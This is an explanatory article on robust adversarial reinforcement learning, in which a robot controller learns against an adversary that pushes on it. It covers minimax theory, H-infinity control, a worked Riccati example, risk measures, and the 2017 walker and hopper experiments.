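# Co-adaptation of protagonist and adversary in adversarial training: why learning against a worst case can help with unforeseen disturbances

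## The two learners and what counts as generalising

Robust adversarial training teaches a controller, or any other system that learns by trial and error, to keep working under adverse conditions. Two learners train at the same time, a protagonist that learns a task and an adversary that learns to make the protagonist fail. The usual example is a simulated walking robot. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) used a two-legged walker with seven rigid links and six motorised joints. The protagonist drives the joints and earns reward for walking. The adversary can only push on the feet, and it earns exactly what the protagonist loses. As the adversary learns to aim its pushes better, the protagonist has to learn a steadier walk to withstand them.

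The method attracted attention because robots trained this way often cope better with conditions that neither learner met in training, such as a heavier body or a slippery floor. It is not obvious why practice against pushes on the feet should help on a slippery floor. Researchers who train language models against learned attackers use the same arrangement, but call the protagonist the defender and the adversary the attacker.

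### The game

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is what the simulator records about the world at one instant. For the walker it is 17 numbers, the angles and velocities of the body. An *action* is what a learner does at that instant. A *policy* is the rule that takes a state and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action, and here it is a small neural network. The *transition* function gives the next state from the present state and action. In a simulator it is the physics engine, with its masses and friction coefficients. The *reward* is a number the learner receives after each step. The states, actions, transition function and reward make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

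That framework has room for only one learner. Anything else that moves has to count as part of a fixed environment. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought in a second learner with the opposite goal. In the resulting zero-sum Markov game both players observe the state and act at once, the next state depends on both actions, and whenever the protagonist receives a reward $r$ the adversary receives $-r$. The objective is

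$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the protagonist's policy and $\nu$ the adversary's, $a_t$ and $b_t$ are their actions in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Each candidate protagonist's score is its expected reward against the adversary that hurts it most, and the formula selects the candidate with the highest score.

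The two players need opposite rewards, but their controls can be quite different, and Pinto and colleagues recommend making them so. The designer can aim the adversary at known weak points or give it powers the protagonist lacks, such as changing the friction of the floor mid-stride.

### Taking turns

An exact solution would require repeatedly solving a small minimax problem, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of available actions. Pinto and colleagues avoid this by training the two players in turn.

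1. Give both networks random parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the simulator with both policies acting, and record a batch of trajectories (the sequences of states, actions and rewards). Pass the protagonist's actions and rewards to a standard policy optimiser, which adjusts the protagonist to earn more. Do this for several rounds, with fresh trajectories each time.
3. Freeze the protagonist and train the adversary in the same way on its own actions and rewards.
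4. Go back to step 2. On the walker the loop ran for 500 iterations.

Freezing one player's policy makes the loop practical. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) notes in its formal set-up that the game then becomes an ordinary Markov decision process for the other player. To the protagonist, a frozen adversary is part of the environment, so the protagonist can be trained with any off-the-shelf learning method.

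The drawback is that each learner improves for a few rounds against an opponent that is about to change. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, trace the scheme to fictitious play, an old procedure from game theory in which each player repeatedly responds to what the other has done so far. It often works well in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to converge.

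### What a minimax policy promises

A *best response* is the policy that earns the most against one fixed opponent. Step 2 of the loop moves the protagonist towards a best response, and step 3 does the same for the adversary. If the two policies become best responses to each other, they form an *equilibrium*, and neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

A *minimax policy* is one whose result against its worst opponent is at least as high as any other policy's. Littman defines optimal policies this way because how good a policy looks depends on its opponent. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that in two-player zero-sum games, the minimax policies are the equilibrium policies. A training loop that reached an equilibrium in such a game would therefore also have found a minimax policy.

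An equilibrium is *pure* if each player uses a single policy, and *mixed* if a player draws its policy at random from several. Some games have only mixed equilibria. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always makes the same choice loses every round to an opponent who plays the choice that beats it. A player who picks each option with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent.

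Whether a robot needs a random policy depends on how its adversary acts. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) compare two designs in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. In one, the adversary takes control with probability $\alpha$ and substitutes its own action, much like a sudden shove. Some deterministic policy is always optimal against this adversary. In the other, the adversary blends its action $b$ into every action $a$ of the protagonist, so the robot carries out $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$, which is closer to a steady force. They prove that the best policy against this second adversary may have to be random.

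The adversary may also need to randomise in a particular way. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky, Du and colleagues imagine a robot learning to walk east in a wind from the north or the south. If the adversary is deterministic, the robot learns which way the wind blows in each state and leans against it, so it may lose its balance once the wind is gone. Drawing each gust at random does not help much, because the gusts cancel out on average and the robot learns to expect that. To make the robot careful, the adversary would have to pick a side at random and blow from that side for the whole walk. The usual policy network cannot represent such a choice, so Vinitsky and colleagues train against several adversaries at once.

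Suppose training does find a minimax policy $\mu^*$, and write $J(\mu,\nu)$ for the expected total reward when $\mu$ meets $\nu$. Let $N$ be the disturbance set, meaning everything the adversary is able to do given its controls and its limits on strength, and let $v^*$ be the value of the game. Then

$$J(\mu^*,\nu)\ \ge\ v^* \quad \text{for every } \nu \text{ in } N.$$

The proof is immediate, since $v^*$ is by definition the least that $\mu^*$ earns over $N$. Because this definition covers only $N$, it implies nothing about a disturbance outside $N$. Vinitsky and colleagues likewise describe the equilibrium as a performance bound "under the specified set of perturbations".

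The members of $N$ are policies, rules that can produce a different push in every state. The bound therefore covers any influence that has the same effect on the walker as some pattern of pushes on the feet within the force limit, even if nothing hostile causes it. It probably does not cover a hard blow to the torso. The method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning if the force limit is zero, while an adversary without a sensible limit can stop the walker from ever taking a step, which leaves nothing to learn from. The bound applies to the exact minimax policy, whereas 500 iterations of turn-taking produce an approximation of unknown quality.

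### Three different tests

Researchers who say that a protagonist "generalises" may be relying on different kinds of experiment. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the word is underspecified until a researcher states what changes between training and testing, since a method that helps with one kind of change could hurt with another. The tests below are all *zero-shot*, meaning the protagonist gets no further training before it faces the new conditions.

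One test of generalisation is to pit a trained policy against a new adversary of the same kind. Littman ran an early version of this test on a small grid game modelled on soccer. He froze each finished policy and trained a fresh "challenger" to beat it. One policy had learned by ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, while playing against another learner of the same design. It won 99.5% of its games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a hand-written one, but none against its challenger. A policy trained with Littman's minimax method won only 53.7% against the hand-written opponent, but it won 37.5% against its own challenger. A true minimax policy would have broken even against its challenger. Pinto and colleagues apply the same test to robots, training a new adversary against the frozen protagonist.

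The new adversary draws on the same disturbance set as the old one, so the minimax bound applies and the result measures how close training came to that bound. However, the new adversary may fail simply because it was poorly trained.

One test of generalisation changes the simulator's physical parameters, and so its transition function, but keeps the task the same. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this dynamics generalisation. Pinto and colleagues trained protagonists at the simulator's standard mass and friction, then varied both in testing. These protagonists performed better than ones trained without an adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues scaled a running robot's torso mass by 0.5 to 1.5 and the friction by 0.1 to 0.9. They also held out a set of tests in which friction differed between parts of the body.

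Whether a heavier torso falls inside the disturbance set depends on what the adversary controls. Pinto and colleagues treat such changes as extra forces, which puts them at least roughly within an adversary's reach. Vinitsky and colleagues class large changes in mass and friction as out of distribution, because their adversary adds its action to the robot's own motor commands and cannot represent those changes. The same experiment can therefore test the minimax bound for one protagonist but not for another, and the reward figures alone will not show which case applies. Much of the confusion about generalisation in this literature seems to come from this ambiguity.

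An adversary that can only push on the walker's feet cannot give it a false reading of its own joint angles. If a protagonist trained against such pushes also copes with faulty sensors, the minimax bound cannot be the reason. It is not always easy to tell from an experiment whether this has happened. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) describes a two-legged robot that faced both pushes to the torso and noise in its commands. Without adversarial training, its success rate fell to 12% at the highest noise levels; with adversarial training, it did much better. This is evidence of robustness beyond the disturbance set only if the adversary could not produce the effects of command noise during training.

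Researchers often summarise such tests by the *generalisation gap*, the average reward under training conditions minus the average reward under test conditions. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy which acts at random will usually have a gap of zero, so the test reward must be reported as well. Vinitsky and colleagues observe that in adversarial training, a protagonist may score well only because its adversary is weak, and a low score can mean a strong adversary or a poor protagonist. Comparing the gaps of two methods is therefore risky unless both are measured from the same baseline, such as nominal performance, the reward with no adversary present.

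### The main alternative

A designer can train a robust robot without an adversary by using *domain randomisation*, which means training across many versions of the environment, with parameters drawn at random from ranges the designer chooses. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck while randomising 95 parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. The simulator drew most of these at the start of each episode and kept them fixed throughout. The policy then worked on a real arm without any training on it.

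In symbols, if $\xi$ is the list of parameters and $p$ the distribution that the designer has chosen, the objective is

$$\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\mu,\xi)\big].$$

Domain randomisation maximises the average return rather than the minimum, so it can select a different policy from the minimax criterion. Suppose one walker earns 100 on nine floors out of ten and nothing on the tenth, while another earns 70 on all ten. Domain randomisation with equal weights picks the first walker because it averages 90, while the minimax criterion picks the second because its minimum is 70 rather than 0.

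The other difference is in how the hard cases are chosen. The adversary learns to find them and can react to the state at every step, whereas domain randomisation draws them from $p$. The choice of $p$ matters a great deal. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) notes that too much randomisation makes policies overly conservative, although the method needs high variability to work. The two methods also overlap. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) counts applying random forces to the robot at every time step as a form of domain randomisation, and a source of random forces is in effect an adversary that never learns.

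### Four explanations and three disputes

Pinto and colleagues argue that pushes should help on ice because a wrong mass or friction coefficient acts on the robot like an extra force, so a protagonist that has learned to resist forces has in effect practised against errors in the model. Another explanation is that training against the worst case penalises sensitivity, which steers training away from policies whose reward falls sharply after a small disturbance. Others credit mutual adaptation, because an adversary that keeps learning keeps finding the protagonist's current weaknesses and turning them into training cases. A fourth view is that variety matters more than the worst case, and that a group of different adversaries or a good random generator could supply it.

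Researchers disagree about whether the two learners reach an equilibrium, how strong the adversary can be before training breaks down, and whether the protagonist learns more from an adversary that adapts than from a fixed one. It is also unclear how often the protagonist becomes robust to disturbances the adversary could not produce, which the minimax bound does not cover.

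## The view that disturbances stand in for errors in the model

Training against pushes could help on an unfamiliar floor if the floor's effect resembles a push. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a floor with more friction than the simulator assumed, which amounts to an extra force against the motion at each point of contact. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers had already proved a version of it for simple systems.

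### A wrong mass as a push

One can rewrite any error in a model as a disturbance. Let $\hat f(x,u)$ be the next state that the model predicts from state $x$ and control $u$, and let $f(x,u)$ be the next state in reality. Then

$$f(x,u) = \hat f(x,u) + w, \qquad w = f(x,u) - \hat f(x,u).$$

Any error in any model can be rewritten as a disturbance $w$ in this way, but this matters for training only if the adversary can produce $w$. Its controls must act in the right direction and with enough force, and it must be able to vary its push from one state to the next, because $w$ changes as the system moves.

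A pendulum makes this concrete. Morimoto and Doya (2005), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a form of reinforcement learning that allows for both disturbances and modelling errors. In an earlier conference version, Morimoto and Doya trained a controller to swing up a simulated pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m. If $\theta$ is the angle from upright and $T$ is the torque from the motor, the pendulum obeys

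$$\ddot\theta = 9.8\sin\theta - 0.01\,\dot\theta + T.$$

They then tested the controller on a pendulum with a mass of 3 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.3 instead of 0.01. Gravity accelerates heavy and light pendulums equally, but the motor now has three times the mass to move:

$$\ddot\theta = 9.8\sin\theta - 0.1\,\dot\theta + \tfrac{1}{3}T.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $w = -\tfrac{2}{3}T - 0.09\,\dot\theta$. The heavy pendulum moves exactly as the light one would if an opponent at the pivot cancelled two thirds of the motor's torque and added a little drag.

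Random noise is a poor substitute for a disturbance like this because it favours neither direction in the long run. Morimoto and Doya make the same point more generally, noting that disturbances caused by modelling errors can be strongly correlated, so the usual assumption of Gaussian noise may fail. An adversary that observes the state can learn to oppose the motor, at least if the controller's torque depends only on the state. Morimoto's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, plots the control and disturbance learned on this pendulum. The disturbance has almost the opposite shape to the control, which is roughly what follows from the algebra for a heavier pendulum.

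### Gain and the small-gain condition

*A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (Başar and Bernhard, 2008) describes the problem as designing a controller that performs acceptably on a family of machines rather than on one. In the 1960s and early 1970s, most engineers either allowed for small deviations from a single model or assumed that disturbances were Gaussian. Some already proposed minimax controllers, which minimise the cost under the worst disturbances or parameter values, but the theory of games that unfold over time was not yet developed enough to provide general methods.

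H-infinity control later supplied them. It takes its name from the mathematical norm that measures a system's *gain*. Suppose a disturbance $w$ goes into the system and an error $z$ comes out, where $z$ collects whatever the engineer wants to keep small. Measure the size of each signal by the square root of its sum of squares over time, written $\|w\|$ and $\|z\|$. The gain is the largest possible ratio between them:

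$$\text{gain} = \sup_{w \neq 0}\ \frac{\|z\|}{\|w\|}.$$

If the gain is 2, no pattern of pushes, however cleverly timed, can produce an error more than twice its own size.

When the disturbance comes from a modelling error, it is part of a loop: a deviation in the state, multiplied by the error in the model, produces a push, which produces a further deviation. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls because it is in such a loop and each sound returns louder than it went in. If the signal shrinks on every trip round the loop, the disturbance dies away. The *small-gain theorem* makes this precise. If a controller holds the gain from $w$ to $z$ at or below a bound $g$, the whole system stays stable under every stable modelling error whose own gain, from $z$ back to $w$, is less than $1/g$. The engineer needs to know only how large the error can be, even if it varies over time or depends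 on past states.

To find such a controller, an engineer can solve a game. Pick a bound $g$ and look for a controller that satisfies

$$\sum_t \left(|z_t|^2 - g^2 |w_t|^2\right) \le 0 \quad \text{for every disturbance, starting from rest.}$$

Moving the second term to the other side shows that this is the same as holding the gain to $g$. The controller is chosen to make the sum small and the disturbance to make it large, so the two are players in a zero-sum game. Başar and Bernhard's book, *H-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*, develops the whole theory from this game. *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems Optimal Solutions and Nonlinear Control* credits Başar with moving from earlier formulations to the game.

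The adversary in this game has no limit on its strength, but it incurs a penalty of $g^2$ for each unit of squared push, so large pushes are worthwhile only if they do a great deal of damage. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) proves that, for linear systems in discrete time, the game and the gain problem have the same controller when this penalty is the square of the gain bound. Adding independent, zero-mean noise to the system changes neither player's feedback rule.

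### A system with one variable

The smallest example has a single number $x$ as its state, such as the distance of a cart from its mark. Without control the distance grows by a fifth at each step:

$$x' = 1.2x + u + w$$

Here $x'$ is the next state, $u$ is the protagonist's control and $w$ is the adversary's push. The protagonist minimises the sum of $x^2 + u^2 - 5w^2$ over all steps, and the adversary maximises it. The penalty weight of 5 on $w^2$ corresponds to a gain bound of $\sqrt5$, about 2.24, where the error includes both $x$ and $u$.

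With no adversary, the best feedback is $u = -0.794x$. Starting from $x = 1$, it leads to a total cost of 1.95.

With the adversary present, suppose the total cost from state $x$ under best play on both sides is $px^2$ for some number $p$. Then

$$px^2 = \min_u \max_w \left[x^2 + u^2 - 5w^2 + p\,(1.2x + u + w)^2\right].$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $u$ and $w$ to zero gives $u = -px'$ and $w = px'/5$. Putting both into the equation for the system gives $x' = 1.2x/(1 + 0.8p)$, and putting that into the cost leaves

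$$p = 1 + \frac{1.44\,p}{1 + 0.8\,p}.$$

This is the one-variable case of the Riccati equation, which *Policy Optimization for $\mathcal{H}_2$ Linear Control with $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) uses to characterise the value of linear games in general. Its positive solution is $p = 2.135$. The protagonist therefore plays $u = -0.946x$ and the adversary plays $w = 0.189x$. This pair is an equilibrium, but that doesn't guarantee that two learners taking turns would reach it.

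At equilibrium the adversary's push is proportional to the state, so the protagonist faces the system $x' = 1.389x + u$. The adversary therefore has exactly the same effect on the dynamics as an error in the model, where the coefficient was assumed to be 1.2 but is really 1.389.

The match holds for the dynamics but not for the objective. A designer who trained a controller at 1.389 would get $u = -0.975x$, which is slightly more forceful than the equilibrium feedback. The difference comes from the penalty on the adversary's disturbance. At each step in equilibrium, this penalty is $5 \times 0.189^2 x^2$, about $0.179x^2$, and the game subtracts it from the protagonist's penalty. The protagonist's net penalty for a deviation is therefore $0.821x^2$ rather than $x^2$, so it corrects deviations a little less hard.

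The table gives the total cost from $x = 1$ when the true coefficient differs from the modelled 1.2 and there is no disturbance. The last row shows the limit of the method. As the price falls towards 2.44, the equilibrium feedback approaches $-1.2x$, and below 2.44 the adversary can drive the cost to infinity whatever the protagonist does. Morimoto and Doya likewise warn that the equations have no suitable solution if the gain bound is too small.

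| Feedback | Price of $w^2$ in the game | True coefficient 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.794x$ | no adversary | 1.63 | 1.95 | 9.14 | infinite |
| $-0.946x$ | 5 | 1.94 | 2.03 | 4.39 | 10.35 |
| $-1.2x$ | 2.44 (limit) | 2.90 | 2.44 | 3.25 | 4.23 |

The equilibrium feedback raises the nominal cost by about 4%, from 1.95 to 2.03, but it cuts the cost at a true coefficient of 1.7 by more than half, from 9.14 to 4.39. Feedback designed with knowledge of the true coefficient would have had a cost of 3.20.

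The small-gain condition explains the column for 1.85. Under the equilibrium feedback, a constant push of 1 moves the resting point of $x$ to 1.34. No disturbance $w$ produces a larger ratio of $x$ to $w$, so the gain is 1.34. An error of $\delta$ in the coefficient adds a push of $\delta x$, and the loop shrinks the signal as long as $1.34\,\delta$ is less than 1. This allows errors up to 0.746, or true coefficients up to 1.946. For the ordinary feedback, the gain is 1.68, which allows errors up to 0.594, or true coefficients up to 1.794. Only the equilibrium controller therefore keeps the system under control at 1.85.

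Some of this improvement goes beyond what the game guarantees. A gain bound of $\sqrt5$ alone covers errors only up to $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.447, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1.647. The ordinary feedback also meets this bound, since its gain with $x$ and $u$ taken together is 2.15. The equilibrium feedback does better when the coefficient is 1.7 because its actual gain is 1.85, well below the bound.

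In this example, the adversary always pushes away from the mark, so the protagonist trains for a system that is less stable than the model. If the true coefficient is 0.8, the system is easier to control than the model suggested, and the equilibrium feedback has a cost of 1.94, compared with 1.63 for the ordinary feedback. The equilibrium feedback has the lower cost only when the true coefficient exceeds about 1.28. A minimax policy limits the damage from all errors of a given size, but it needn't outperform an ordinary policy on each of them.

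### From equations to learned controllers

The equations for a robot are rarely simple enough to solve this way. Morimoto and Doya's contribution was to have both players learn from experience. They gave the protagonist an additional reward of $g^2 w^2$ for withstanding each push, which is another way of writing the adversary's penalty. To check the method, they ran it near the upright position, where the pendulum is almost linear and the exact answer is available. The learned values converged to the solution of the Riccati equation, although the learner started from a controller that already kept the pendulum stable.

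The full swing-up has no such solution to compare with. The robust controller could swing up the 3 kg pendulum with friction 0.3, but a controller from standard reinforcement learning could not. On the original pendulum, the standard controller needed fewer swings. As in the one-variable system, the robust controller does somewhat worse when the model is right and much better when it is wrong.

The theory also predicts that a tighter gain bound will make a controller more tolerant of errors in the model, and Morimoto tested this. He trained one controller without an adversary and others at several gain bounds, all with a 1 kg pendulum, then looked for the heaviest pendulum that each could swing up and balance. The limit was 1.70 kg without an adversary, 1.76 kg with a gain bound of 0.6, 2.00 kg with 0.5 and 2.50 kg with 0.4. The thesis gives one figure per setting, so any single difference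 could be due to chance, but the results for all five bounds he tried fall in the predicted order.

The adversary's torque acts on the same joint as the motor, so it can reproduce the effect of extra mass almost perfectly. Tolerance to extra mass also grows as the adversary's pushes are penalized less. This is probably the clearest evidence that disturbances stand in for errors in the model.

Gu, Jia and Choset (2019), in *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, built a physical version using a pendulum, a half-metre aluminium rod with two motors on the same axis, one for each player. They left the adversary's motor attached but unpowered while training the standard controller, so that both controllers learned with the same friction. They tested with changed masses and external blows, and report that adversarial training improved performance both with and without disturbances. The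 controllers learned in simulation and then had some further training on the hardware, so the transfer was not zero-shot.

The theory fits walking robots less well. In a linear system, a push ten times as large causes a deviation ten times as large. A walking robot recovers from small pushes but falls over after a large one, so no single gain describes it across all its states. Reinforcement learning also usually discounts later rewards, and good discounted performance does not by itself guarantee stability.

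Pinto and colleagues also replaced the penalty on the adversary's force with a maximum force, so whether the adversary can reproduce a modelling error may depend on the state. In the one-variable system, a true coefficient of 1.7 acts like a push of $0.5x$, which is 0.5 when the cart is one unit from its mark and 5 when it is ten units away. An adversary with a maximum force of 1 can reproduce this error only within two units of the mark, whereas one whose force is penalized but not limited can reproduce it anywhere.

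The maximum force is easy to set and understand, which may be why it became common. Some recent work returns to ratios between damage and disturbance. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) trains a controller for a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) by treating H-infinity control as a game between two learners. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) bases adversarial reinforcement learning on the ratio of cost to disturbance.

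### The adversary's strength as a percentile

Pinto and colleagues give another reason to expect robustness, which starts from bad luck rather than from forces. Suppose a robot will face conditions drawn at random from some distribution, so that its return varies from one draw to the next. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction $\beta$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho \mid \rho \le Q_\beta(\rho)\right]$$

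Here $\rho$ is the return and $Q_\beta(\rho)$ is the value that a fraction $\beta$ of returns fall below. When $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the average return, and as $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches the minimum return.

The uneven walker in the earlier example earns 100 on nine floors out of ten and nothing on the tenth, while the steady one earns 70 on all of them. The uneven walker has the higher ordinary average, but it averages only 50 over the worst fifth of cases, so the steady walker does better by that measure. The preference switches when $\beta$ is one third.

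A designer can optimise this quantity by drawing many masses and friction coefficients and training only on the worst runs. Pinto and colleagues cite EPOpt, which works similarly, but propose using the adversary to create the bad runs instead. They argue that because the adversary minimises the protagonist's reward, it will shift training towards runs from the worst percentiles, and that its maximum force can replace $\beta$. Giving the adversary more force concentrates training on lower percentiles, but with too much force the sample of runs becomes so biased that learning is unstable.

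Thinking of the adversary's strength as a percentile is helpful, but the correspondence is loose. A percentile is defined only relative to a distribution of conditions, which a force limit does not specify. Pinto and colleagues give no formula for converting a force into a percentile.

CVaR does have an exact adversarial form, but its adversary changes how often the robot meets each condition instead of acting on the robot's feet. CVaR equals the lowest average this adversary can cause if it may multiply the probability of each condition by at most $1/\beta$. When $\beta$ is one fifth, the adversary can raise the share of bad floors from a tenth to a half, and the uneven walker's average drops to 50, as before.

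For linear systems there is also an exact link between the pushing adversary and attitudes to risk, but it involves a different measure of risk. *Policy Optimization for $\mathcal{H}_2$ Linear Control with $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ Robustness Guarantee* traces to work from the 1970s the result that solving the zero-sum game is equivalent to minimising the logarithm of an expected exponential of the cost. In the one-variable system, one can remove the adversary, add Gaussian noise with variance 1 and minimise

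$$10\,\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{C/10}\right]$$

where $C$ is the total of $x^2 + u^2$ over a long run. The best feedback is again $u = -0.946x$. Each additional 10 units of cost multiplies a run's weight by about 2.7, so the expensive runs dominate. Lowering the adversary's price has the same effect as increasing the weight on bad runs. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) extends the equivalence to controllers that add random variation to their own inputs, which corresponds to a game in which the adversary disturbs both the state and the input.

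Pinto and colleagues were therefore right that a stronger adversary can be equivalent to a greater aversion to bad outcomes. However, the exact result applies to an adversary that is penalized for pushing and to an exponential measure of risk, while Pinto and colleagues limited the adversary's force and measured risk with a percentile.

### The experiments of 2017

Pinto and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks, and the published version adds a four-legged robot called Ant. They chose where the adversary could push on each body. For each task they trained 50 protagonists from different random starting points, and another 50 policies with the same policy optimiser and no adversary. All the policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

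The table gives the average reward of the best policy from each group, with one standard deviation, when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Task | Where the adversary pushed | Plain training | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | centre of the pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
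| Hopper | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |
| Ant | all four feet | 5299 ± 91 | 5482 ± 28 |

With no adversary present, the best policies from adversarial training outscored the best baseline policies by about 7% on HalfCheetah, 8% on Walker2d and 3% on Ant. Both groups reached 1000 on the pendulum, and adversarial training lowered the score by about 1% on Swimmer and slightly less on Hopper. For the best policies, then, the abstract's claim that the method outperforms the baseline even without an adversary holds only in part.

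The claim is better supported by the average over all 50 runs, which was higher with an adversary on Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. On Hopper the results also varied much less between runs. Pinto and colleagues note that on hard tasks such as Walker2d, only a small fraction of training runs normally produce a stable walk. On Hopper and Swimmer, where the average rose but the best score did not, the adversary seems to have reduced the number of poor runs without improving the good ones.

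Treating disturbances as stand-ins for modelling errors cannot explain a better nominal score. If plain training had found the best policy for the undisturbed robot, no other policy could score higher there, just as no feedback in the one-variable system can achieve a cost below 1.95 at the modelled coefficient. The gains on HalfCheetah and Walker2d mean that plain training did not find the best policy, and that the adversary somehow helped the protagonist get closer to it. Any explanation has to concern the learning process rather than the equilibrium it reaches.

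Pinto and colleagues tested changes in mass by altering the mass of the torso or the pendulum. The standard torso mass was 6.36 for HalfCheetah and 3.53 for Hopper and Walker2d. They left out Swimmer because changes in mass and friction hardly affect it, and left Ant out of the mass test for a similar reason. In the remaining tasks, the policies trained with an adversary kept more of their reward as the mass changed. The results for friction were similar, and the policies trained without an adversary lost much of their reward once friction moved away from its training value. When mass and friction varied together on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the adversarially trained policies did better for most combinations.

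The adversaries' learned behavior gives this explanation some support. When the pendulum was tilting and the cart stood still, the adversary pushed the pendulum further in the same direction. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pendulum, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more to stay underneath. On Hopper, the adversary pushed against the motion while the robot was in the air, and counteracted gravity and reduced friction while the foot was on the ground.

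A foot's grip depends on how hard it presses on the ground as well as on the friction coefficient, so an upward force on the foot has much the same effect as a lower coefficient. Hopper's adversary therefore imitated a slippery floor, and a protagonist trained against it had in effect already practised on one.

Disturbance forces are a less convincing stand-in for errors in mass. A torso that is 1 kg too heavy adds a downward force of 9.8 newtons while the robot stands still, and more when it lands. HalfCheetah's adversary could imitate some of this by pushing on the torso. Hopper's adversary could push only on the foot, yet Hopper also became more tolerant of changes in torso mass. Perhaps forces on the foot reproduce enough of a heavy torso's effect on the leg, or perhaps the protagonist gained from something else and part of the modelling error lay outside the disturbance set. Pinto and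 colleagues did not run the same test on protagonists trained against adversaries that pushed in different places, so their results can't separate these possibilities.

Pinto and colleagues also compared their method only with plain training. The baseline policies had been trained with one mass and one friction coefficient, so almost any variety in training might have helped them. Pinto and colleagues considered training across many parameter values but rejected it, arguing that nobody could list every parameter that might differ between the simulator and the world. That argument supports using an adversary when the designer does not know what will change, but it does not show that the adversary would have beaten domain randomisation over mass and friction, the two quantities they tested. A later attempt to reproduce the benefit with a single adversary failed.

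## The view that worst-case training works by penalising sensitivity

The adversary's main effect may be to make the policy less sensitive in general, which would make Hopper's tolerance of a heavier torso less surprising. A policy whose reward hardly changes when something pushes the foot might also cope with a heavier torso, even if no push on the foot resembles extra weight. On this view, the adversary acts as a *regulariser*, a term added to the training objective to favour smoother or simpler solutions.

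### The linear case

Suppose a loss depends linearly on two inputs, with weights $w = (3, 4)$, and an adversary can add a small perturbation $\delta$ to the inputs. The loss then rises by $3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$. If the Euclidean length of $\delta$ cannot exceed 0.1, the most harmful choice is $(0.06, 0.08)$, which adds 0.5. If each coordinate has its own limit of 0.1, the adversary pushes both to the limit and adds 0.7. In general, for a bound $\varepsilon$,

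$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + \varepsilon\,\|w\|_*$$

where $\|w\|_*$, the *dual norm*, is the largest value of $w\cdot b$ over all $b$ of size at most 1. For a Euclidean limit this is the length of $w$, here 5. For a limit on each coordinate it is the sum of the absolute weights, here 7.

The right-hand side contains no adversary, so training against the best possible attacker is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, point out that two standard machine learning methods, the support vector machine and the Lasso, are worst-case problems of this kind, although each is usually written with a penalty.

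The penalty still depends on what the adversary can change. An adversary that can alter only the first input adds 0.3 to the loss for weights $(3, 4)$ and nothing for weights $(0, 5)$, even though the latter are more sensitive to the second input. So a policy that becomes less sensitive to the adversary does not necessarily become less sensitive to other disturbances. It may do so in a neural network, where many inputs pass through the same weights, but that claim needs evidence.

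### Penalties for a sequence of decisions

A robot's current action affects which states it reaches later, so the linear identity does not apply directly. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove an equivalence for *robust Markov decision processes*, where the rewards and transition probabilities can lie anywhere in an uncertainty set around a known model. A policy's score is its return under the worst member of that set. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and an adversary that chooses errors separately in each state.

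Suppose first that only the rewards are uncertain, and that the errors across the actions in state $s$ have a Euclidean length of at most $\alpha_s$. The policy's worst-case value then equals its ordinary value with a penalty of

$$\alpha_s\,\|\pi_s\|$$

at each visit to $s$, where $\pi_s$ is the list of probabilities the policy gives to the actions. With two actions, $\|\pi_s\|$ is 1 for a policy that always makes the same choice and 0.71 for one that mixes them evenly. If the actions are worth 10 and 9.8 and $\alpha_s$ is 1, always choosing the better one guarantees 9, while the even mix guarantees 9.19. The mix does better because the adversary has to split its budget between the two actions.

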